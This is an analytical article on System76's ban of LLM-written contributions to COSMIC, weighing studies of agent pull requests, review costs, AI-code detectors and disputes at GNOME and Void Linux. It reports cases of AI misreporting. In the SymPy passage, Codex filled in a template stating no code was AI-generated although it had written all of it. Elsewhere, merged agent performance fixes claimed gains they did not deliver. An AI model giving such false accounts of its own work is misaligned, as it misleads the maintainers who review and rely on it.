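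In the average project, one-time contributors sent few of the extra pull requests. The 294 repositories together received about 520 more pull requests a week than projected, and only about 25 of them came from one-time contributors. Regular contributors sent the rest, and their merge rate fell by just 3.5%. Maintainers accepted a much smaller share of one-time contributors' pull requests than before.

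Afroz and colleagues couldn't see who had used an LLM. Maintainers may have become stricter with newcomers in 2025, or the job market may have pushed more people to pad their GitHub profiles. The researchers repeated the analysis as if the turning point had been 2024 and found no significant effect on pull requests, which makes a gradual drift less likely. Their data end in December 2025, before most of the growth that Raskin and colleagues found.

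One-time contributors are also not quite the group Soller complained about, because they don't include first-time contributors who later submit another pull request. People whose first attempt succeeds are presumably more likely to come back, so the merge rate for all first attempts is probably somewhat above 40%.

### Merge rates for agents and people

Other researchers have compared pull requests they could trace to a coding agent with pull requests from people. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) covers changes of all kinds. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) covers only changes meant to make a program run faster or use fewer resources. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers only such changes, and compares agents and people within five repositories. Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in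 *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, studied 349,156 pull requests to the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. The last row of the table shows their figures for agents that worked through a developer's own account.

| Pull requests | Agent-written: share merged | Human-written: share merged |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of change | 76.8% | 82.8% |
| Performance improvements | 54.4% | 73.3% |
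| Performance improvements, five repositories | 41% | 80% |
| Infrastructure files, agent using a developer's account | 87.4% | 78.9% |

When Barrak and colleagues compared infrastructure pull requests within the same repository, they found that maintainers merged agents' work 4 percentage points less often than people's, although the overall figures seem to favour agents. This can happen if people use agents mostly in repositories that accept nearly everything. Suppose one repository merges 95% of its pull requests and another merges 50%. Agents that work mainly in the first will have a higher overall merge rate than people who work mainly in the second, even if both repositories slightly favour human work.

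Barrak and colleagues also looked at pull requests that an agent's own account had opened or that carried an agent's signature. Maintainers were 8.4 percentage points less likely to merge these than human pull requests that made the same type of change in the same repository. Reviewers may distrust anything with an agent's name on it, or people who let an agent open the pull request may check it less carefully, but the data can't separate these explanations.

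These gaps are real, but most are too small to fit Soller's description. If people's pull requests succeed 80% of the time and agents' succeed 72% of the time, reviewers still accept most of the agents' changes. Only the comparison of performance work in five repositories comes close to his description, and that is a narrow sample of a difficult kind of change.

A merge also doesn't prove that anyone read the code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of a human review. But according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests with no review fell from over half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for people's pull requests. Older merge rates therefore come partly from projects that merged agents' code without reading it. COSMIC requires approval from two teams, so those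 rates probably overstate how often it would merge the same code.

### How much reviewing they take

These researchers all used the dates and comments that GitHub records instead of timing reviewers at work. Those records are a poor substitute because a pull request can wait three days for a review that takes ten minutes.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that merged pull requests from agents had a shorter median time to merge than people's in every month of its data. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that all five agents it covers had faster merges on average than people, though four of the five drew more comments. This may be because people give agents narrower tasks, which reviewers can settle quickly. The timings also exclude rejected pull requests, which are the ones System76 was worried about.

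AI-generated code compares less favourably on the number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The increase per pull request is modest, but it would matter much more to a project if the number of pull requests also rose or if most of the conversations ended in rejection.

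Rahman, Alam and their co-authors also surveyed 239 people with experience of reviewing code. Respondents didn't treat AI authorship as a reason to reject a contribution. They said the effort of reviewing it depended on whether the change had a limited scope, whether the contributor had tested it beyond the project's automated checks, and whether somebody would answer questions and maintain the code later. These are opinions about imagined and remembered cases, but they match the rules that LLVM and Linebender have adopted.

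### After the merge

If reviewers let bad code through, somebody will eventually have to undo or repair it. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) checked whether pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 were reverted, or undone, within 90 days of merging. The revert rate was 11.5% for people, 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex and 14.5% for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own. The rates for GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code did not differ significantly from the rate for people.

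Kraishan identified reverts from the commit messages of later changes to the file each pull request had altered most. This method misses cases where someone rewrote the code without saying so, and it can wrongly count reverts of unrelated changes to the same file. People also choose which agent gets which task, so Codex may have had easier work. Still, the results aren't evidence that agents' merged code is generally much worse, and the agents in the study are now well over a year old.

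Studies disagree about how long LLM-written code survives before someone changes it. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways to find out why. Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, nearly always lasted longer than human code. For Devin, the result depended on the method. Code that lasts isn't necessarily good, since people also leave code alone when they don't understand it or nobody uses it.

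*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) found that agents' code in 182 repositories didn't need more maintenance overall, but it needed more bug fixing and introduced more security weaknesses. The extra burden was larger in projects that merged more code without review. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the same design to their own data, the result on bug fixing depended on how they identified which later edits were bug fixes.

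Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eighteen improved performance as much as claimed, three improved it by less, and nine gave no significant gain or made it worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed how the program behaved on inputs that the tests didn't cover. The study didn't run the same checks on human fixes, which also often come without measurements. But the results show why a reviewer can't just trust a fluent description and a passing test.

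They also managed to re-run 23 fixes that maintainers had rejected, and six produced the claimed improvement. The pilot was small, with only three runs of each fix, mostly on workloads an agent had built, but it suggests that reviewers reject some useful changes.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI-written code can succeed on a large scale. The study tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output per engineer with AI. Developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

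The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. Reviewers still merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%. The pull requests also became larger, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. AI may not account for all of the doubling. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they could attribute an increase of about 50% to that developer's own use of AI.

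Much of the extra work fell to reviewers, who each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The company coped partly by having people review a smaller share of them. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. After the June 2025 announcement, AI-authored pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size.

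So even in a company where AI worked well, writing code faster meant more reviewing. That supports the part of Soller's argument about workload, but not the part about acceptance. The company could also avoid some reviewing by merging a colleague's change without anyone reading it, an option COSMIC's current process doesn't offer.

Reverts are a crude measure of quality. Developers often fix a bug without undoing the change that caused it, and some problems take longer than a few months to appear. The researchers conclude only that quality didn't drop suddenly. The company was keen on AI and set no limit on what developers could spend on it, so its results are probably better than a typical firm's.

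### Why the results differ

The developers at that company knew the code, worked on things their employer wanted and could answer a reviewer's questions. A stranger using the same agent may have none of these advantages.

Qi and colleagues found signs of this in the performance fixes they studied. Maintainers merged 31–37% of the fixes from agents with little or no track record in the repository, but 70% from agents with a strong one. They found little connection between acceptance and the content of the fix, its description or its tests. When the person running the agent also had the right to merge changes, that person accepted the agent's fixes about as readily as their own. Such a person may be too generous to their own agent, but they also know what the project needs before starting the agent.

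Whether an LLM-written pull request is worth reviewing depends a great deal on whether anybody asked for the change. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) reports that maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample. Most rejections had more to do with the project than with faults in the code. For example, another developer had already made the change, or the pull request was too large. An employee would usually know about the other developer's work and could ask before writing 2,000 lines, while a first-time contributor to COSMIC might not know whom to ask.

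The age of the models also explains some of the difference. Much of the evidence on merge rates and reverts comes from 2025 agents, which were far weaker than today's. In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in a comparison Anthropic published in November.

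Benchmark tasks are set in advance, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model picked something the project wanted. About half of the best model's changes still failed. A contributor who tested the changes and discarded the failures could do much better than 49.1%. One who submitted everything would leave that sorting to the reviewer, but even then the acceptance rate would exceed the 40% at which newcomers matched regulars in the invented review-hours example, if the project wanted the changes and each took half an hour to review.

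This makes it hard to argue in late 2026 that LLM-written code is too poor to be worth reading. A stronger objection is that strangers send code nobody asked for, a problem that better models help less with. The number of pull requests that maintainers called slop stayed near its peak through the summer of 2026 even as models improved. More people were probably using agents by then, so the count doesn't show that each pull request was as bad as before.

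### Which of these resembles COSMIC

Soller was talking about first-time contributors and unplanned changes, so the one-time contributors in Afroz and colleagues' study are the closest match. Maintainers merged roughly 40% of their pull requests in 2025, including the handwritten ones. If the rate was lower for those who used an LLM, and lower in 2026 than in 2025, Soller's "few" is quite plausible. The company that He and colleagues studied is a better guide to what would happen if System76's own developers used agents. Volunteers who have contributed to COSMIC for years fall somewhere in between, probably closer to the employees.

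*On Autopilot?* (2026) seems to contradict the idea that newcomers with LLMs are a burden. It compares pull requests that people wrote with and without AI, and groups them by the contributor's code ownership, roughly the share of the code that is their work. When contributors with little ownership used AI, their pull requests got through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. Without AI, these contributors' pull requests took longer.

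But 79% of the merged pull requests in the AI group had no review or comment from anyone except their author. If nobody else looked at them, they aren't evidence of how much review such work needs. Many may come from projects where the author could merge the change alone, which newcomers to COSMIC can't do.

### What COSMIC's own records could show

The public figures for COSMIC don't show whether LLM-written pull requests are worth reviewing. The media player's high merge rate dates from mid-2025, well before Soller's complaint. Neither that figure nor the more recent counts separate newcomers from regulars or LLM-written code from handwritten code.

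Most of the records needed to test Soller's claim are public. For each month from early 2025 to September 2026, someone could list every pull request to COSMIC's components and note whether its author had contributed before, whether the team had agreed to the change beforehand, how many rounds of review it took and whether a maintainer merged it. If Soller is right, LLM-written pull requests from first-time contributors should have become more common during 2026, and maintainers should have merged only a small share of them.

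The share of LLM-written pull requests that reviewers merged would need to be compared with the share for handwritten ones from first-time contributors. If both were low, the problem was inexperience or poor planning, and limits on newcomers would have addressed it more directly than a ban on LLMs. If the handwritten share was much higher, the ban would have a stronger basis. The same comparison for regular contributors would show whether the rule needed to cover them.

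COSMIC is an unusually good place to try this because contributors had to disclose LLM use until October, though many probably didn't. In the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected, only 14% of authors disclosed AI use at the outset, though not every project required it. Barrak and colleagues found further cases by searching for traces that agents leave in the change history, such as a line naming Claude Code as co-author. A contributor who pastes code from a chatbot leaves no such trace, so some LLM-written work would still end up in the handwritten group and make the two groups look more alike than they were.

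Someone would also have to read the rejected pull requests. Kauffmann's remark in August suggests that reviewers were already wary of large LLM-written changes, and a low merge rate could partly reflect that wariness. The low rate would support Soller if reviewers mostly cited bugs, duplicated work or features the team didn't want, but it would be much weaker evidence if they often said only that the code looked AI-generated.

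Even a small sample could be useful. If reviewers had merged 3 of 30 LLM-written pull requests, the underlying acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%, well below the roughly 40% for one-time contributors elsewhere. Only System76 could supply the remaining figure, the time its reviewers spent on each pull request. Two or three people recording their review time for a few weeks before the ban would have been enough for a rough estimate.

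## What a ban does in practice

System76 asks contributors to confirm that their pull requests contain no LLM-generated content. This saves reviewing time only if people who would have sent LLM-written code stay away, write the code themselves, or omit the confirmation, so that a maintainer can close the pull request unread. If they confirm falsely, reviewers get the same pull requests as before and know less about them, because nobody who does so will also say which parts an LLM wrote.

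### Whether contributors obey

Linebender objects that such declarations are redundant and unverifiable. Nobody can verify COSMIC's, but it isn't redundant, because it shows people the rule before they submit, and someone who signs it can't easily claim ignorance later.

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, accepts AI-generated code, but its pull request template asks contributors to name the tool and the lines it wrote. Many contributors deleted the question. Benjamin (2026) reported in *PR descriptions being deleted* on 22 February that the maintainers had already closed ten pull requests that day because contributors had removed the template text. Aaron Meurer, another SymPy developer, suspected that nearly all such contributors had bypassed GitHub's website, mostly because an agent had opened the pull request for them. They may never have seen the description box.

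If the same happens at COSMIC, a missing confirmation is an easy-to-check and fairly good sign of a careless submission. But agents can fill in templates too. Benjamin had written a change with OpenAI's Codex, then started a new session and asked it for a description. Codex found the template, completed it, and wrote that ChatGPT had helped only with the text and no code was AI-generated. In fact, Codex had written all the code under Benjamin's guidance, and Benjamin hadn't used ChatGPT. The new session may have had no record of the earlier work.

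A false confirmation on a COSMIC pull request wouldn't prove that a person had lied, since an agent could fill in the template for a user who never reads it. Meurer suggested rewording SymPy's template so that it also works as a prompt, because an agent will read it even if the user doesn't. A plainly worded ban might then stop some pull requests before they are submitted.

When projects ask contributors to disclose AI use, few pull requests include a disclosure. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined eight scientific Python projects whose templates all ask about AI. In the median project, 4.56% of the pull requests from 2026 disclosed AI use. The paper treats this as a minimum for actual use. Nobody knows the true share, so the figure doesn't show how many contributors hid their use of AI.

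*The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits, nearly all of which mentioned an AI tool. Only 30% clearly credited AI with writing code. The share was about 80% for Claude and 9% for Copilot. Claude Code adds a credit line by default, so the gap may have more to do with settings than with honesty.

Some contributors don't disclose their LLM use, for reasons that seem good to them. Zhaoyang Li, a Linux kernel contributor, explained on a mailing list that an LLM had written the first version of a patch. Li had seen no clear consensus on AI-assisted work at the time and apparently relied on a thorough manual review instead of mentioning the LLM. Li said the final patch was identical to what a person would have written. A COSMIC contributor could easily reason the same way about a ten-line fix.

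Written policies may make people more open about using AI. Chen and co-authors found more disclosure and richer review discussions in repositories with explicit AI policies, according to a survey of reviewers by Rahman and colleagues. This is a correlation, and a project may write a policy because its maintainers already ask about AI.

The finding may not apply to bans either. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (2026) notes that contributors may fear different treatment if they label their work as AI-assisted, and that many projects therefore say they don't intend to police the use of tools. A COSMIC contributor who discloses LLM code can expect to have the pull request closed. None of these studies measured how many people obey an outright ban.

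### Detecting LLM-written code

Software can't yet reliably tell whether a person or an LLM wrote a piece of code. In December 2025, *AI Code in the Wild* noted that there was no widely accepted, high-precision tool for detecting AI-generated code in real projects. In October 2026, a large test by Horikawa, Li and colleagues, *Agent or Human?*, found much the same. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories, removed the lines in which agents identify themselves, and checked how well several detectors could separate agents' commits from people's.

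The best detector had an AUC of 0.859, which means it rates a random agent commit as more suspicious than a random human commit about 86% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. But agents had made only 5.9% of the commits, and at that share only a third of the commits it flagged were by agents. It also missed half of the agents' commits.

The true figure is probably somewhat better than a third. Horikawa and colleagues counted a commit as human if it carried no sign of an agent, but users of Claude Code and Cursor can switch those signs off. Some of the apparent false alarms may therefore have been written by agents.

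Most of the signal came from the commit message, the short note that goes with each change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's messages were 73 words long, compared with 10 for people's. The best detector's AUC fell to 0.716 when it had only the code. Horikawa and colleagues also compared Claude Code's commits with human commits of similar size from the same repository and month. Their two main detectors then scored 0.543 and 0.600, not much better than guessing. A COSMIC contributor who pastes in generated code but writes short messages by hand would remove most of what these detectors use.

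Detectors also have trouble with tools they weren't trained on. When the researchers left Claude Code out of the training data, the detector that had done best overall scored 0.524 on Claude Code commits. Another detector's score for Copilot fell from 0.83 to 0.61 within ten months as Copilot's output changed.

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) found that the rate of false alarms varied by programming language, and that the worst language's rate was about ten times the overall rate. System76 would need to know the rate for Rust before acting on a flag. The paper also warns that highlighting individual suspicious lines is much less reliable than judging a whole file, although a reviewer might well find the highlights more convincing.

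People can disagree about a pull request even when they have all the evidence. Horikawa and colleagues describe a change to an open source media player that touched 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the decision. The contributor said that AI had only helped with autocompletion, and nothing in the commits showed otherwise. Under COSMIC's wording, the maintainer wouldn't have had to decide whether this was true, because autocompletion from an LLM already counts as generated content.

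### How a detector's flags go wrong

How far a maintainer can trust a detector depends heavily on the share of pull requests that are LLM-written. In a hypothetical example, a project runs a detector on 100 pull requests. The detector catches 80% of the LLM-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of the handwritten ones.

| | 30 are LLM-written | 5 are LLM-written |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-written, flagged | 24 | 4 |
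| Handwritten, flagged by mistake | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| LLM-written, missed | 6 | 1 |
| Share of flags that are right | 87% | 46% |

In the first column, the detector flags 24 of the 30 LLM-written pull requests (80%) and an average of 3.5 of the 70 handwritten ones (5%), so 87% of its flags are right. In the second column, it flags 4 of the 5 LLM-written pull requests and an average of 4.75 of the 95 handwritten ones, so only 46% of its flags are right. Closing every flagged pull request in that case would turn away more honest contributors than rule-breakers.

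If people obey a ban, the project moves from the first column towards the second. The same detector's flags are then less likely to be correct, because fewer pull requests contain LLM-generated content.

The best detector that Horikawa and colleagues tested is worse than the invented one. It caught half of the agents' commits and, judging by its other figures, wrongly flagged about 6% of people's. If agents had made 30% of the commits, about 77% of its flags would be right at those rates. A maintainer could reasonably use such a score to decide which pull requests to ask questions about, but not as grounds for closing one.

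### A rule without detection

Some supporters of bans accept that bans can't be enforced. In *The GNOME LLM Policy That I Want*, GNOME developer Jordan Petridis (2026) proposed that nobody should use LLMs to create or modify anything submitted to GNOME. On how to enforce this, Petridis writes "You can not", and expects people to keep sending LLM-generated code. Petridis thinks such policies should shape social norms by stating which behaviour the project wants and rejects, and shouldn't micromanage how developers work.

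Petridis also argues, on practical grounds, that GNOME needs new volunteers and that few talented young people will want to spend their free time reviewing chatbot output for the benefit of a handful of companies. In this view, a ban shows them that GNOME values people's work. If Petridis is right, a ban that many people ignore could still attract some of the contributors a project needs most, but the post gives no evidence that it does.

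The draft comes with guidelines that reviewers can check. Contributors must be able to explain their changes, know the problem area, and fix the cause of a bug, not just its symptoms. The draft also warns that contributors may have to prove that their code meets the policy. That is a strange demand, since hardly anyone could prove that they typed a function themselves, and the draft admits that nobody can enforce the policy.

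Norms work best on people who care what the maintainers think of them. Someone who hopes to contribute to COSMIC for years has much more reason to respect the rule than someone who wants one merged pull request for their GitHub profile. Soller's complaint was about first-time contributors, so a norm may have the least effect on the people System76 most wanted to reach.

A rule also helps the maintainer, who can close a pull request without debating its quality. Benjamin wants every SymPy contributor to state explicitly whether they used AI for a similar reason. If somebody writes that no code came from AI when it obviously did, a maintainer can close the pull request because the statement is false. This works when the evidence is plain, such as an agent's name in the commit history. When a maintainer only suspects AI use, they end up arguing about the contributor's honesty instead of the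 code's quality, which is likely to be more unpleasant.

Projects already rely heavily on closing submissions quickly, which was the most common countermeasure in the policies that Hora and colleagues read. Banning or blocking users came second, at 20.8% of the total. Maintainers can do both without a tool to detect LLM-generated content, if they accept that they will sometimes be wrong.

### GNOME's rules and its security reports

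GNOME, the desktop System76 used before COSMIC, has no single rule on AI, and its components set their own. The calendar application accepts no code or documentation from LLMs, as Pixel Magazine reports, and some components also refuse generated bug reports. Emmanuele Bassi, one of GNOME's leading developers, introduced a policy in early 2026 for GTK, the toolkit behind GNOME's applications. In *Exit Music for a Film*, Bassi (2026) is unhappy with the policy but describes it as harm reduction, meant to shield GTK from the most basic slop.

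Refusing bug reports caused a particular problem for security. Michael Catanzaro, who had coordinated GNOME's vulnerability reports since November 2020 with support from Red Hat, wrote *Please Do Not Ban AI-Assisted Issue Reports*. *Единственный координатор уязвимостей GNOME покинет проект на фоне роста числа ИИ-отчётов* (unclestephen, 2026), a Russian news report, says that Catanzaro examined more than a hundred apparently AI-written reports in one busy four-week period. Experienced researchers had used models to find real bugs that might otherwise have gone unnoticed for a long time, while inexperienced people sent exaggerated or useless reports.

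Bassi is much more negative about the same flood of security reports. Bassi says maintainers had to ignore the wording to find out whether a report contained anything, and that the senders all wanted publicity from a CVE, a public identifier for a security flaw. Both descriptions can be true, since a report can contain a real bug and still be exhausting to read.

GNOME vulnerability reports normally arrive in a private tracker, and the coordinator passes each one to the component concerned. In July, Catanzaro changed this procedure for components that ban all AI content. Catanzaro would now close a suspected AI report and tell the maintainers only that it existed. Ordinary GNOME maintainers have no access to the tracker, so they could know about a possible flaw in their program but be unable to read the details. Catanzaro suggested that these projects add an exception for vulnerability reports.

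For all other purposes, Catanzaro chose to treat AI-written and human-written reports the same. Senders rarely admitted to using an LLM, and reports made without one were becoming rare. The time before a report becomes public fell from 90 days to 30, whether or not an LLM wrote it.

Catanzaro also said the work was becoming tiring and announced plans to end it, accepting no new reports after 1 November and making a final handover on 1 December. Nobody else was tracking GNOME's security problems at the time.

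### The GNOME proposal of November 2026

At the end of October, GNOME adopted a formal process for decisions its developers can't agree on. According to OpenNET's *Проект GNOME внедрил новый процесс принятия решений на основе RFC* (2026), someone publishes a proposal, called an RFC (request for comments), and others raise concerns. The proposal is then revised to address them, and a final 14-day comment period follows before the project accepts or rejects it.

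Bassi used the process on 19 November to propose a default AI policy for GNOME components that had none. The policy would have barred LLM use in public but allowed it in private. Any component could have replaced it with its own rule, so a team that liked coding agents could have opted out, which made the policy much weaker than COSMIC's ban in that respect. Bassi expected at least 90% of the reactions to the proposal, including anger from people who use LLMs.

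Allan Day, interim executive director of the GNOME Foundation, which supports the project, gave a surprising response. Bassi understood him to mean that nobody should have opened the RFC without first asking the community and the companies on the Foundation's advisory board, because those companies might move their resources elsewhere. Bassi also says that a manager at Red Hat, Day's employer, had made a thinly veiled threat about resources. In another comment, someone complained that the proposal had come too early, although Bassi thought the community had already spent a year falling apart over AI.

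Bassi withdrew the RFC and announced a break from GNOME on 27 November. *Эммануэль Басси покидает GNOME* (yorshka, 2026) reports that Bassi was the main or only developer of many components and asked others to take them over. These components include json-glib, which handles JSON data, and libgweather, which supplies weather information.

Day (2026), in *On the AI RFC*, gives a different account of the comment. Day says they wrote it as an ordinary Foundation member and wanted the companies' views as information for the RFC, not to overrule the RFC. Day denies taking instructions from Red Hat and apologises for not making clear that the comment was personal, but confirms that some volunteers had stepped back from GNOME over the affair.

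Bassi's departure shows that a project can lose people when it declines to restrict AI, though that wasn't the only cause. Bassi was also worn out by slop and a year of arguments, and was angrier about how colleagues treated the proposal than about disagreement over AI. We can't learn much from the departure about how a ban works, because GNOME never adopted the proposed one.

### Void Linux's 113 packages

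Void Linux, a small independent distribution, lost a maintainer in September 2026 for the opposite reason. Its rules allow contributors to use AI for research and learning, but they must write everything they submit themselves, including issues and comments. Linuxiac's *113 Void Linux Packages Orphaned Following AI Policy Dispute* (2026) reports that Andrea Brancaleoni, a long-time contributor, was updating the programming language Go and published an analysis of which packages the new version affected.

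A member of Void's core team asked how Brancaleoni had prepared the comparison. *113 пакетов в Void Linux остались без сопровождения* (2026) reports that Brancaleoni named an AI agent, OpenCode, and the model behind it. The member refused to read through generated text and quoted the rule. Brancaleoni replied that the text was easy to understand and its information sound. The member answered that vouching for the text made no difference, because an AI had written it.

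Brancaleoni responded with a thumbs-up and gave up 113 packages, including Kubernetes, Terraform and the Docker command-line tool, which many professional developers use. Void still offers all of them, but nobody is responsible for updating a package until another contributor adopts it. The update to Go 1.27.1 that started the argument was also closed.

Void enforced a rule about prose against an experienced maintainer, in a case that involved no generated code. The maintainer had told the truth when asked and would have had no trouble if they had lied. Pasting the same analysis into a Pop!_OS issue would also break System76's rule.

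The core team member had a reasonable point, since a long generated comparison takes time to read even if it is correct. But the project probably spent far less time reading Brancaleoni's analyses than it will now spend finding people for 113 packages. It could have asked for a three-sentence summary instead.

GNOME and Void lost people on opposite sides of the debate over LLM contributions, and KDE's argument in September exhausted supporters of a compromise. Nobody has counted how many contributors leave projects over strict rules and how many leave over permissive ones. The GNOME and Void cases suggest that projects can lose established maintainers as well as newcomers. Bassi and Brancaleoni each maintained a large amount of software, so each departure left more work behind than the loss of dozens of first pull requests would have.

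### Newcomers and security reports

There is less evidence about newcomers, because people who read a rule and decide not to contribute leave no record. Rahman and colleagues cite older research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but under 2% of the commits. A project that loses some of them loses little code. Losing the occasional person who would have stayed for years would matter more, and no project can tell in advance who that is.

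In another study that Rahman and colleagues cite, about 30% of people surveyed after a project rejected their pull requests said the rejection had demotivated them or discouraged them from contributing again. Under COSMIC's old rule, reviewers rejected most large LLM-written changes after the contributor had done the work. A newcomer who sees the ban before starting avoids that, and might write something small by hand instead. The ban is worse for newcomers who notice it only in the pull request template, after finishing the code, and worst for those who wrote everything themselves and are falsely accused of using an LLM.

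GNOME's experience is the clearest warning of what a ban can do to security reports. Some of the hundred or so reports described real flaws, and Catanzaro's procedure would have kept such reports from the people who could fix the flaws. unclestephen doesn't say how many reports were real or how many concerned components with a ban, so we can't work out how many real reports went unread. The Pop!_OS rule covers issues, has no exception for vulnerabilities, and lacks GNOME's partial remedy of having somebody tell the maintainers that a report exists.

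Accepting everything also burdens developers. *AI Slop Is Wasting Open Source Developers' Time* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that Linux kernel developers removed nearly 9,000 lines of code and documentation for a driver that apparently nobody used but that kept attracting LLM-written reports of supposed security holes. They also revised their guidance for people who use AI to find bugs. Donaldson, a columnist, wants projects to close unverified AI reports and block repeat offenders, but does not object to a report whose sender has checked the bug and can explain it.

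A project can adopt that position while still banning generated code, because checking a bug report is different from maintaining a feature. If a report includes steps that trigger the flaw, a developer can often confirm it in minutes, whoever wrote the text. System76 could ask for those steps and accept the report even if an LLM wrote it.

### COSMIC since October 2026

Little is public about how COSMIC's ban is working. The reports by Linuxiac and OpenNET date from its first days, so they give no results. System76 doesn't appear to have published how many pull requests it has closed under the rule, how many people have complained, or whether it now receives fewer LLM-written changes. Two of the first readers to comment on OpenNET's report praised the decision, but there is no sign that they contribute to COSMIC.

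COSMIC releases have continued since the ban, with Linuxiac reporting version 1.12 on 1 December. Development has not collapsed, but the releases are weak evidence of the ban's other effects, because System76's own staff do much of the work and some of the changes in that version may predate the ban.

GitHub's public records would show how often maintainers closed a pull request because the confirmation was missing. A low number could mean that people had stopped sending LLM-written code, that they were giving false confirmations, or that maintainers were overlooking missing confirmations.

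Comparing pull requests from before and after the change would be difficult too. Pop!_OS 26.04 came out on 24 November and will have brought new users, some of whom will send their first pull request. The ban also ended the disclosures that showed which changes an LLM had helped write, so nobody can use contributors' statements to track the LLM-written share across October.

A better measure would be how long COSMIC's regular contributors wait for a first review. System76 wanted to reserve reviewing time for them, and measuring their wait doesn't rely on anyone being honest about using LLMs. If their pull requests get a first review sooner than they did in the summer, and the team hasn't hired more reviewers, the rule is probably helping. Two months with a major release in the middle is a short period to judge by, so figures from spring 2027 would be more reliable.
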